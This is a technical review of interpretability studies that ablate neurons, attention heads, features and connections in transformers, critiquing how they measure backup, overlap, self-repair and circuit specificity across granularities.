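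When the individual scores sum to a negative number but the group's score is positive, the additivity gap is positive, which indicates backup. Mishra calls this pattern cancellation, but if positive and negative effects simply cancelled, they would also cancel in the sum, and the sum would match the group's score.

The difference between the group's effect and the sum of the single effects could also be a measurement error. The single effects are mostly smaller than the floor, and each is measured as the loss in an ablated run minus the loss in the intact run. If the intact run's loss is slightly too high, perhaps because that run goes through slightly different code, every measured effect is too low by the same amount. The sum of 100 single effects contains this error 100 times, while the group's effect contains it once.

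A very small shared error in the single-neuron measurements would be enough to explain the summed effects. If a typical group of 100 neurons has an effect near the floor of 10⁻⁴, the summed effects are near −10⁻³, an average of −10⁻⁵ per neuron, which is a tenth of the floor in size. A shared error would also explain why all 50 sums had the same sign, which is otherwise surprising for effects that are supposed to be noise.

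This explanation is a conjecture, and Mishra's paper neither raises it nor rules it out. One could test it with sham ablations, overwriting each of the 5,000 neurons with its own unchanged value, using the same code and the same intact run. The results would then be summed in the same groups of 100. If the sums were also near −10⁻³, the sign disagreement would be an artefact, but if they centred on zero, a shared error of this kind could not explain it. Another test would be to split each group into 2, 10 and 100 pieces, because a constant error adds the same amount for every extra piece, whichever neurons it contains, while real interactions need not follow that pattern.

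It is also unclear how Mishra obtained the single-neuron effects that were summed. The paper describes the group effects as measured ablations, but it names attribution patching, a gradient estimate, as its method for neurons. That estimate had failed Mishra's own validation test, with a rank correlation of 0.65 against true ablation. If the sums are gradient estimates, they equal the gradient estimate for the whole group, and the wrong sign could merely mean that the loss curves upwards between the intact and ablated values. Detecting this would require true ablations of the single neurons, since sham ablations would not reveal it.

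Mishra argues that the estimation method does not matter, because the true effects of single neurons are below the floor. That is a good reason to distrust both a ranking of single neurons and the signs of their effects, and the claim of cancellation depends on those signs. Mishra also acknowledges that the neuron results come from one model family and one kind of task.

### Attention heads

Many heads have effects large enough to measure individually, so the gaps are easier to interpret. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested groups of heads in six language models on induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, so only the copy was predictable, by looking back at the first block. In GPT-2 small, the average loss was 12.6 on the first block and 0.2 on the second.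 The difference is the induction gain, and Wang scored each ablation by the share of this gain it removed.

Wang first picked the five heads in each model that attended most strongly to the token they should copy. Mean-ablating all five removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, depending on the model. In GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, the ablation had little effect on it.

Wang also sorted the heads into communities by using the models' weights to estimate which heads can pass information to one another. The community with the most induction heads had 30 heads in GPT-2 small, including all five from the list. In some larger models, one or two of the five fell outside it. The table splits each community into its listed induction heads and the rest, and gives the share of the gain that each ablation destroyed.

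| Model | Listed induction heads | Rest of the community | Sum | Whole community | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 133.7% | 94.7% | −39.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 80.1% | 93.4% | +13.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.0% | 102.0% | 103.0% | 108.5% | +5.5 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7% | 100.5% | 164.2% | 101.3% | −62.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 18.5% | 92.1% | 110.6% | 86.2% | −24.4 |
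| Pythia 2.8B | 35.7% | 96.9% | 132.6% | 97.1% | −35.5 |

In four models, the effects of ablating the parts separately add up to more than the effect of ablating the whole, which means the parts' effects overlap. Wang treats GPT-Neo as a caveat because ablating random heads also destroyed most of its gain. The loss was 63.5% for random groups the same size as the community and 97.1% for groups that also matched its layers. The communities in the largest models are also very broad. The one in Pythia 2.8B contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads.

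Part of the overlap comes from a ceiling on how much ablation can destroy. Once the copied block is as hard to predict as the first block, the model has lost the whole gain, and further ablation can't destroy much more. If ablating one part of the community destroys 61% of the gain and ablating the other destroys 73%, ablating both can't destroy 134%. Given the size of the separate effects, the negative gaps in these models were close to inevitable, and they may be weak evidence that the heads do the same job.

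Wang separately ablated three groups that make up GPT-2 small's 30-head community: the five induction heads (60.8%), one head that attends to the previous token (1.9%) and the remaining 24 heads (13.5%). These add up to 76.2%, less than the 94.7% for the whole community. This three-way split therefore shows backup, whereas splitting the same heads into two groups showed overlap.

The interaction terms explain how this can happen. Ablating the previous-token head and the 24 others together removes 72.9% of the gain, 57.5 points more than the sum of their separate effects. This is strong backup, but the two-way split doesn't show it because it groups these heads into one component. The effects of that component and the induction heads overlap by 39.0 points. In the three-way split, this overlap offsets part of the backup, leaving the observed gap of 18.5 points (57.5 − 39.0).

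GPT-2 small could show this pattern if it had several routes for passing the induction heads information about which token came before which. Removing one route would then do little, while removing all of them would leave the induction heads without their input, so removing those heads as well would have less further effect. Wang's data do not establish this explanation. The estimate for the 24 heads is also uncertain, because ablating one of the five random control groups of that size destroyed 36.1% of the gain.

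Wang also ablated groups of neurons, ranked by how strongly their weights connect them to the induction heads. In GPT-2 small, ablating the top 100 neurons removed 0.6% of the gain, the top 300 removed 3.4%, and the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 random neurons. Ablating ten times as many neurons therefore did about 30 times as much damage, even though the added neurons ranked lower. The rise was even steeper in Pythia 160M, from 0.2% to 37.1%. Neurons backing each other up would produce this pattern, but so would a ranking that fails to put the most important neurons first. Wang did not ablate the neurons individually, so the data can't distinguish these explanations.

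Backup appears more clearly in a much smaller network. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to sort lists of numbers and scored their 16 heads and four MLP blocks by ablation. Some components had large gradients but small ablation scores. Ablating one of these components alone reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of them together reduced it by 43.8.

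Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that factor compares the joint effect with the average single effect. If the effects were additive, the joint effect would equal their sum. Ye flagged 35 heads over ten training runs, or three to four per run, so the single effects would add up to about 11 points. The joint effect is roughly four times that sum, which is still a large positive gap.

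The result varied a great deal between training runs that differed only in their random seed. In one run, ablating components singly improved accuracy by half a percentage point on average, but ablating them together reduced it from 73% to zero. In another, single ablations reduced accuracy by 9 points on average, and the joint ablation reduced it by only 14. Since these two drops differ, the joint ablation must have included at least two components, so their individual drops summed to at least 18 points. The joint drop was smaller than that sum, which means the components' effects overlapped.

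### Features

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that researchers hope corresponds to a single concept. Researchers usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ablating a feature removes its direction from the sum. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells.

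Kendiukhov chose eight sets of three features, with one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven of the sets, all three features related to the same biological process, such as cell division. He ablated every combination in 200 cells and recorded the effect on features in layer 17, using the standardised difference d (the change in the average, divided by the spread between cells). For three features, the redundancy ratio is

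|d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|).

A ratio below 1 means the joint effect is smaller than the sum. The median ratio for pairs in an earlier study was 0.74. For triples from the same process, the average was 0.59. Across 5,000 measured effects on later features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum, 5.8% were about equal to it, and only seven were larger.

These results suggest overlap, but the formula exaggerates it because the denominator ignores the signs of the individual effects. Suppose that ablating A, B and C separately changes a later feature by 3, 2 and −1, and that the effects add exactly. The joint effect is 4 and the denominator is 6, so the ratio is 0.67 even though the components don't interact. Noise also lowers the ratio, because random errors make the absolute values larger and the denominator contains more of them than the numerator. If the effects were pure noise of equal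 size, the ratio would be around 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triples.

Kendiukhov interprets the fall from 0.74 to 0.59 as redundancy that deepens with the number of features. However, a triple contains three pairs, and the overlap within each pair also lowers the triple's ratio. If all the effects have the same sign and every pair has a ratio of 0.75 (the average within these triples), the three pairs' overlaps together remove half of the summed effect, so the triple's ratio would be 0.50 with no further interaction. The observed ratio of 0.59 is higher, so the three-way interaction appears to be slightly positive, with no sign of additional redundancy that arises only among three features.

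The choice of features also makes overlap more likely. Features from layers 0, 5 and 11 that relate to the same process may form a chain, in which the early feature helps to activate the later ones. Ablating the early feature would then weaken the later ones, leaving less for their ablation to remove. Eight triples in one model are also a small sample, as Kendiukhov notes.

### Connections

Researchers can also ablate a single connection, so that one later component stops receiving an earlier component's output while the others still receive it. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) studied circuits made of such connections and tested whether training can reduce the number of connections a behaviour needs, using four simple language tasks and eight models. To ablate a connection, Senthil Kumar replaced its signal with the one from a matched prompt that has a different correct answer.

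The training procedure alternates between removing the connections with the lowest gradient scores and training a small set of added weights so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's predictions. If accuracy or general language ability falls too far, it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one. The resulting circuits were smaller than those found by the best search of the original model in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

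Senthil Kumar then ablated the connections in each circuit one at a time and measured the share whose removal reduced accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. In the original models' circuits, which were chosen to match the accuracy of the condensed circuits, the median share was 0%. In the condensed circuits, it was between 2.5% and 15%, depending on the task. But removing an entire condensed circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact reduced median accuracy on the induction task from 100% to 0%, whereas removing the same number of random connections reduced it only to 96%.

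The 5-point threshold makes it hard to judge from the 0% whether the original circuits are full of backup. Accuracy can fall by at most 100 points, so if effects add and no ablation helps, at most 20 connections can each lower it by 5 points. The 19 original circuits that Senthil Kumar matched to the smallest condensed ones had a median of 416 connections, and in a circuit of that size at most 5% of connections could pass, even without any backup. The share that passes should rise as a circuit shrinks, and in condensed circuits of eight connections or fewer, every connection passed. The difference before and after training therefore reflects the size of the circuits as well as how their connections depend on one another.

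Senthil Kumar tested for interactions more directly by ablating every pair of connections in 48 condensed circuits, 169,476 pairs in all, and found them in every circuit. Of the strong pair effects, 87% were smaller than the sum of the two single effects. Senthil Kumar suggests this is because removing one connection can eliminate much of the correct answer's lead, which leaves less for the second removal to reduce.

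Condensation may also remove backup before anyone tests for it, because the procedure keeps connections that matter when the model is working normally, and backup parts contribute little then. In the "Mary and John" task, earlier research on GPT-2 small had identified three main heads that copy the right name and eight backup heads that mainly take over when those are missing. The condensed circuit kept all three main heads but only five of the backups, while the circuit from the original model had seven. A condensed circuit can therefore show overlap even if the original model has plenty of backup.

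### Self-repair

Those eight heads are an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a network change what they do after an earlier part is ablated, restoring some of the lost output. One can measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the correct answer's lead over the alternatives. The total effect is how much that lead falls when one ablates the component and lets the later layers respond. If a head adds 2 points to the lead but ablating it lowers the lead by only 0.5, the later layers have restored 1.5.

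Self-repair leads to backup in the sense used here. If the repair comes from a second head that normally does nothing, ablating that head alone has no effect. Ablating the first head alone has an effect of 0.5 points, and ablating both has the full effect of 2 points, so the gap is +1.5. A single-head ranking would give the second head a score of zero and understate the importance of the first.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer in a language model, a later attention layer often compensated. They named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers tend to suppress the model's most likely next token. When an ablation weakens that token, these layers suppress it less, which partly offsets the ablation's effect. The effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which disables random units during training and might be expected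 to make a network robust to missing parts.

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families, using ordinary text. Self-repair was common but usually incomplete. It varied widely between prompts and sometimes overcompensated. They traced part of the self-repair to the rescaling step before a model's final output. This step brings the residual stream to a standard size, so if an ablation makes the stream smaller, the step magnifies everything that remains. Rescaling alone could restore as much as 30% of a head's direct effect. They attributed another part to small sets of neurons that normally suppress an answer and stop doing so after the ablation.

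Repair from rescaling can follow the removal of a neuron, a head or a layer. It doesn't depend on a spare component, so no grouping of heads would capture it. A backup head is a specific component, often in a later layer than the head it replaces. When it is, ablating one whole layer at a time still separates the head from its backup, as ablating single heads does. To detect this kind of backup, a study has to ablate heads in different layers together.

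Wang and Ye both attribute their positive gaps to this kind of compensation, but neither shows that the surviving components changed their behaviour. A threshold can produce the same gap without any other component responding, as in the earlier example of two neurons, either of which can keep a later one switched on. Recording the remaining components' outputs before and after each ablation would distinguish between these explanations.

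### Why some studies find backup and others overlap

One cause is that damage grows unevenly as more components are removed. When Mishra removed heads from the small reasoning model, starting with the least important, accuracy stayed near its full level at first and then fell sharply. It had halved by the time 40 of the 336 heads were gone. The fall was so steep that removing heads in larger steps skipped the range between 50% and 25% of the original accuracy, so Mishra had to remove them one at a time to find it.

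With a curve like this, changing only the size of the groups can change the sign of the gap, even though the parts relate to one another in the same way. Suppose a network has ten interchangeable parts, and removing two lowers accuracy by 5 points, removing four by 95, and removing eight by 100. Removing two groups of two lowers accuracy by 5 points each when done separately but by 95 when done together, so the gap is +85 (backup). Removing two groups of four lowers it by 95 points each separately but by 100 together, so the gap is −90 (overlap).

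How a study selects components pushes its results towards one end of the curve or the other. Ye selected components whose individual ablation scores were low compared with their gradients. Components with small individual effects can still have a large joint effect, and they are likely to include any backups that exist. In the models where Wang found overlap, at least one part of the community removed most of the gain when ablated alone, so ablating a second part could remove little more. Senthil Kumar's training removed connections that the behaviour didn't need, and the remaining connections mostly overlapped.

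The effect of ablating a group also depends on how its parts are arranged. Parts in a chain, as Kendiukhov's features may be, tend to have overlapping effects, while parts that work in parallel can compensate for one another if some are removed. Wang's 30 heads seem to include both arrangements.

Measuring the correct answer's lead instead of accuracy helps remove some of these causes, although the lead can still level off once the model has lost the relevant information. Repeating the test with groups of several sizes would show whether the gap's sign depends on the amount of damage. If the sign is the same when the total damage is small and when it is large, the curve is a less likely explanation, and the parts probably depend on one another.

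## Do head-level and neuron-level circuits support the same conclusions?

Researchers can find a circuit by ranking either heads and MLP blocks or single neurons, then keeping the top ones. Li and Subramani did both for the same models and tasks and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Circuits of heads and blocks stayed much the same across examples of a task, but ablating them hurt other tasks about as much as the task they were found on. Circuits of neurons varied between examples but were specific to their task. However, component size is not the only thing that changes between the two levels.

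### How Li and Subramani compared the two levels

The experiments used two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the "Mary and John" task (indirect object identification, or IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 components at the coarse level (heads and MLP blocks) and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons at the fine level.

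Li and Subramani estimated the scores from gradients in two ways. EAP-IG is a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the original prompt and a corrupted prompt with a different answer. RelP calculates only one gradient, treating some of the model's nonlinear operations as fixed.

For each of 1,000 examples, they kept the top 10% of components as that example's circuit. (They also tried cut-offs from 1% to 30%.) The components that appear in at least half of these circuits form the task's consensus circuit. They then calculated three quantities:

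- Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit, averaged over examples.
- Necessity compares the consensus circuit with a random control drawn from the rest of the model, which is meant to match it in number and type of components. It is the accuracy with the control ablated minus the accuracy with the circuit ablated, divided by the intact model's accuracy.
- The specificity gap, as before, is a task's loss of accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus its average loss from ablating the other five.

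They measured accuracy on 200 new examples per task. They actually ran the ablations, so gradient estimates affect which components are in a circuit but not the measured damage.

| Circuits | Estimate | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Specificity gap in points (zero ablation) | Specificity gap in points (mean ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
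| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The reuse figures are probably somewhat too high. They closely match the size of the consensus circuit divided by the size of an example's circuit, which equals reuse only if every consensus member appears in every example. Each member appears in at least half of the examples, so true reuse is at least half of these figures, and the contrast between the levels would remain after correction.

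Component circuits also overlapped more between tasks than neuron circuits did. With EAP-IG, two tasks' component circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). Neuron circuits hardly overlapped, except for the two sets of science questions. But the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of estimate changed the list of heads and blocks more than the choice of task did.

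### How much of the model does each circuit contain?

Ten percent of a model's components can contain far more of the model than 10% of its neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, 10% of the components is 24, and EAP-IG selects MLP blocks for nearly all of them. The consensus circuit for addition consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which contain 221,184 of its 239,616 MLP neurons. The neuron-level circuit for addition has only about 850 neurons, because few neurons recur across examples. Ablating the component-level circuit therefore removes about 260 times as many neurons. In Llama 3.2 3B, the component-level circuit for addition includes all 28 MLP blocks.

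A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks will probably fail at any task, whichever task the blocks were chosen for. Some of the overlap is also unavoidable, because any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 must share at least 18. The small specificity gap for these circuits is therefore weak evidence that individual blocks have no specialised role.

MLP blocks may rank so high because each one pools thousands of neurons. Gradient scores add up, so a block can outrank a head even if none of its neurons is important alone. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six tasks' circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker, which is common in heads that contribute little on a given input. The other two attended to tokens that mattered for the task, such as digits in addition and names in IOI.

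The size of the circuits also causes a problem for the random control. Going by the circuit sizes and compositions that Li and Subramani report, the EAP-IG component circuits contain more than half of the model's MLP blocks in all 30 combinations of model and task. Too few blocks remain outside the circuit for a control to match it in both the number and type of components, which makes the necessity of 0.56 hard to interpret. RelP's circuits in the two Gemma models are small enough to allow a proper match, and their necessity was only 0.11 and 0.08. At the neuron level, plenty of neurons always remain for a control. The problem doesn't affect the specificity gap, which doesn't use the control.

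Several results suggest that specificity depends on how much of the model the circuits remove:

- Neuron circuits became less specific as they grew. When the cut-off rose from 10% to 30%, the gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP.
- RelP's component circuits in the Gemma models, which contain between 4 and 13 MLP blocks, had gaps of about 13 points. In the other three models, the RelP gaps were close to zero.
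- At the 1% cut-off, the component circuit for addition was specific in most models.

Li and Subramani also split each pair of component circuits into shared and unshared parts, using only components that appeared in every example. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so whole heads and blocks can be quite specific to one task. For each of the other five tasks, however, ablating the unshared components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Large circuits probably explain some of the low specificity at the component level, but not all of it.

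The specificity of the neuron circuits is harder to attribute to size. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the hard science questions has about 170 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits average about 2,600. Ablating the hard questions' own circuit removed more than half of the accuracy on those questions. Ablating another task's circuit removed less than a third on average, although one of those circuits was for the closely related easy questions. If only size mattered, ablating the larger circuits would have removed more accuracy.

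Li and Subramani tested no blocks of intermediate size, such as 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, so their results can't show whether specificity declines gradually as neurons are merged or drops at a particular size. Merging the neurons also meant removing many more of them, and the results can't separate the effects of these two changes.

### Does the missing attention explain the contrast?

Leaving attention heads out of the neuron-level analysis could matter most for IOI, since earlier work on GPT-2 small explained that task almost entirely with heads. Li and Subramani found that ablating the neuron-level IOI circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged. If heads are mostly responsible for choosing the right name, no set of MLP neurons could be the whole circuit.

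But the missing attention components can't explain the overall contrast. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG component circuits, so ablations at both levels affect almost only MLPs. Yet the specificity gaps in these models were 0.4 and 1.1 points for components and 26.0 and 31.4 points for neurons.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with 425,984 features from sparse autoencoders. They took these features from the residual stream, which contains the outputs of both the heads and the MLP blocks. The feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of a task's original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. The feature circuits averaged 226 features, about a tenth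 the size of the neuron circuits.

Including attention in this way didn't change the IOI result either. Ablating the 256 features in the IOI consensus circuit left accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani ablated each example's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, so its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples. This is plausible, since the names differ. But an example's own circuit contains roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, so the second ablation also covered several times as many features as the first. Ablating equally many features from another example's circuit would help show whether the drop was due to which features were ablated or how many.

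The feature experiment doesn't test granularity alone, because features are directions in the residual stream, not pieces of a head or block. They also leave some of the stream's variance unexplained, as much as 53% in one layer. Splitting only the MLP blocks, the refinement mentioned earlier, would test the role of attention more directly.

### Are neuron circuits really unstable?

The low reuse of neurons seems to conflict with Arora and colleagues' finding that a few hundred neurons can account for a behaviour across many sentences. In their subject-verb agreement task, a prompt such as "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences from each of four templates and tested the top-ranked ones on 40 new pairs.

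Their tests measure how much of the correct verb's lead over the wrong one remains after mean ablation. Faithfulness is the share that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit, and completeness is the share that remains after ablating the circuit itself. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both scores. The same neurons also worked on new sentences, so at least some of them must have the same role across examples.

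Reuse can be low even if this is true of every task, because it counts all members of a circuit equally. An example's circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 24,000 neurons. If the same 200 did all the essential work in every example and the rest were noise, reuse would be below 1%. Li and Subramani's necessity figures support this, since ablating the few neurons that recur did a great deal of damage. Reuse is therefore a poor guide to whether a task has a stable core of important neurons.

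A stricter cut-off should reveal such a core more clearly. At the 1% cut-off in Gemma 2 2B, the consensus circuit for addition is about 15% as large as a single example's circuit, up from 4% at the 10% cut-off. The ratio also rises for the other five tasks, but it reaches only 1.5% for the hard science questions. Arora and colleagues' sentences follow fixed templates, while the science questions cover many subjects, so different questions may really need different neurons.

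Arora and colleagues also describe one neuron with a consistent role. They asked an instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they traced a circuit of 257 neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. Rescaling the activation of one of these 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions.

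Their comparison of hidden neurons with output coordinates, described earlier, shows that importance can appear more concentrated in one set of components than in another even when every component is a single number. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden neurons in each MLP block and only 4,096 output coordinates, yet the circuits of hidden neurons were far smaller. Circuit size also depends on how importance is estimated. With integrated gradients, which averages gradients much as EAP-IG does, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than feature circuits to work as well. RelP removed that difference, so a study that used only integrated gradients could have concluded that features are the more compact basis.

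### Splitting heads as well as MLP blocks

The toolkit CircuitKIT can compare the two levels with the same coverage, because its finer setting splits heads as well as MLP blocks. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) tested the toolkit on IOI in Llama 3.2 1B in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used EAP-IG scores to keep the top 70% of components at each level, which is 371 of 528 heads and blocks and 825,754 of 1,179,648 "neurons".

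They then tested each circuit's sufficiency, or how well it works alone, by zero-ablating everything else and measuring the correct name's lead over the wrong one. On their scale, 1 is the intact model's lead and 0 is its lead on a corrupted prompt. The circuit of heads and blocks scored 0.35, and the neuron circuit scored 0.24. When they replaced activations outside each circuit with those from the corrupted prompt instead of zeros, both circuits scored 1.00.

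The difference of 0.11 comes from one model, one task and one random seed. Seth and colleagues also ran the coarse version of this test on six models, and scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00, so the effect of granularity is small compared with the variation between models. The choice of estimate mattered more at the fine level. With a simpler gradient method, the score was 0.22 for heads and blocks but −0.35 for neurons, and the isolated neuron circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

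Most of the "neurons" in this comparison seem to be output coordinates of attention heads rather than MLP neurons. The total matches 8,192 hidden neurons in each of 16 MLP blocks plus 2,048 output coordinates for each of 512 heads, which would make 89% of the fine units attention coordinates. As explained earlier, there is less reason to treat such coordinates as natural parts of a model. Keeping 70% of the units at each level therefore keeps different mixtures of attention and MLP computation. It also leaves most of the model in place, so this test can't show whether a small circuit would suffice at either level.

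### Learning circuits at several levels together

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) searches for coarse and fine circuits in one training run rather than separately. Every attention block, MLP block, head and neuron in GPT-2 gets a mask between 0 and 1. A value of 1 passes on the normal activation, 0 replaces it with the activation from a corrupted prompt, and values in between mix the two. Training adjusts the masks to preserve the model's predictions and the correct answer's lead, with a penalty for each mask that stays on. At the end, every mask becomes either 0 or 1, and switching off a block also switches off all the neurons inside it.

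The experiments covered three tasks: IOI, the "greater-than" task with years, and choosing the pronoun that fits a name. The first three columns of numbers below are the reported results, and the last is calculated from them.

| Task | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | Hidden MLP neurons removed | Hidden neurons removed within the remaining blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 76.4% | 50% | 73.6% | 47% |
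| Pronouns | 77.8% | 75% | 91.1% | 64% |
| Greater-than | 93.8% | 50% | 90.9% | 82% |

The IOI and greater-than circuits each keep half of the MLP blocks, which suggests that they use the MLPs equally. But they differ clearly at the neuron level, where the greater-than circuit keeps about a third as many neurons as the IOI circuit. Haider and colleagues write that most MLP blocks are essential for IOI while most can be removed for greater-than. Their counts don't support this claim about blocks, but they do support a similar claim about neurons.

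The circuits remained accurate, scoring between 95.8% and 99.2% on the three tasks. An earlier method that prunes connections between heads and blocks reached similar accuracy without removing any MLP blocks or neurons. This suggests that many neurons inside a coarse circuit aren't needed for the task, as Hanna and colleagues found in the greater-than circuit. But the smaller circuits matched the original model's full set of predictions less closely on IOI and pronouns, so some of the removed neurons probably affected the predictions in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

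The comparison with earlier methods changes both the search procedure and the granularity. Training the same masks with and without the neuron masks would show whether the finer level changes which heads and blocks are kept. The percentage removed at each level also depends partly on how strongly training penalises masks at that level. And if several sets of neurons can perform the task, training needs to find only one of them, so a neuron it removes may still be important when the whole model is running.

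### Keeping whole components or only their selected connections

Granularity can also affect how researchers test a circuit after finding it. Many search methods select connections between components rather than the components themselves. Suppose a head sends its output to ten later components and the search selects only one of those connections. Edge-level evaluation, a strict test, keeps that connection and ablates the other nine. Source-level evaluation keeps all ten because the head is the source of at least one selected connection.

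Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared the two tests on a copying task much like Wang's induction test, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew tokens from four frequency bands in the training data and added a control condition with tokens from the whole range. They ran the search three times for each model in each condition, which gave 75 circuits. A circuit's apparent accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under source-level evaluation than under edge-level evaluation.

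Both tests start with the same selected connections between the same heads and MLP blocks, so the 85-point difference comes from what the researchers leave running during the test. It is not evidence that splitting heads or blocks would have produced a different circuit, but it does show that two studies could report very different accuracy for the same circuit. Li and Subramani avoid this problem by defining circuits as sets of components and ablating whole components.

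Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that incomplete overlap between circuits doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses different mechanisms. The circuits for copying rare and common tokens contained different connections, but the connections found for only one frequency band also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished those circuits.

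Neuron circuits could have the same problem. If several neurons can do the same job, small differences between prompts may decide which of them rank in the top 10%, and reuse would be low even though the computation is the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied connections between heads and blocks, so it is still unknown whether this happens with neurons. One could test this by keeping only the neurons selected for one example, ablating the rest and checking whether the model can still answer other examples of the task. The problem affects the specificity gap less than reuse or overlap, because the gap measures how the model's answers change when the selected neurons are ablated.

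## How much of a difference comes from component size and number alone?

The two levels that Li and Subramani compared differ greatly in the size and number of their components. Ablating a larger component may do more damage regardless of what its neurons compute, and the number of components alone can make importance look more or less concentrated, even if the components don't interact.

### Disturbances of matching size

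When a researcher replaces a block's output x with its average x̄, the effect on the residual stream is the same as adding a perturbation,

Δ = x̄ − x.

Ablating a block may worsen the model's performance because it removes what the block computed, or because that point in the network is fragile and any perturbation of the same size would do similar harm. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tried to separate these explanations by pairing every ablation with a size-matched null, a perturbation applied at the same place with the same length but in a scrambled direction.

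MambaVision is a family of image classifiers with two kinds of block for passing information between patches of an image. Attention blocks compare the patches directly, while Mamba blocks process them in order and keep a running summary. The smallest model, MambaVision-T, has six of each. It correctly classifies 82.2% of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, choosing among 1,000 classes. Kousar and Zia ran their tests on all 50,000 images.

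Suppose that a block's output has four channels, or coordinates, and that mean ablation adds (3, −1, 0, 2) to the stream at some patch. There are two ways to scramble this:

- The shuffled null moves the same numbers to different channels, for example (0, 3, 2, −1).
- The sign-flip null leaves each number in its channel but reverses some signs at random, for example (3, 1, 0, −2).

All three vectors have a length of √14. Kousar and Zia kept each rearrangement fixed across images and patches, and used ten shuffles and three sets of sign flips for each MambaVision-T block. The sign-flip null is the weaker control because it leaves the real perturbation unchanged in about half of the channels. Its advantage is that it never puts a large value into a channel that normally carries small ones.

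The content effect of a block is the accuracy under the null minus the accuracy under the real ablation, in percentage points. It is positive if the real ablation lowers accuracy more than the null does.

The null keeps the block's normal output in the stream and adds a scrambled perturbation of the same length. An effect of zero therefore means that removing the output does no more damage than adding the perturbation. The rest of the network may still use the output.

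### When is a difference small enough to ignore?

In MambaVision-T, ablating a single block lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 points, and the nulls did similar damage. Ablating the most damaging block, L2B4, lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, compared with 1.29 points under the shuffled null. After correcting for the number of tests, Kousar and Zia found that real ablation did significantly more damage than the shuffled null in only one of the 12 blocks.

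The other 11 showed no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the damage is equal, because a noisy measurement can miss a real difference. Ablating the first Mamba block did 0.28 points of damage. Its content effect was +0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to +0.19. This interval is compatible both with no content effect and with one that makes up two-thirds of the damage.

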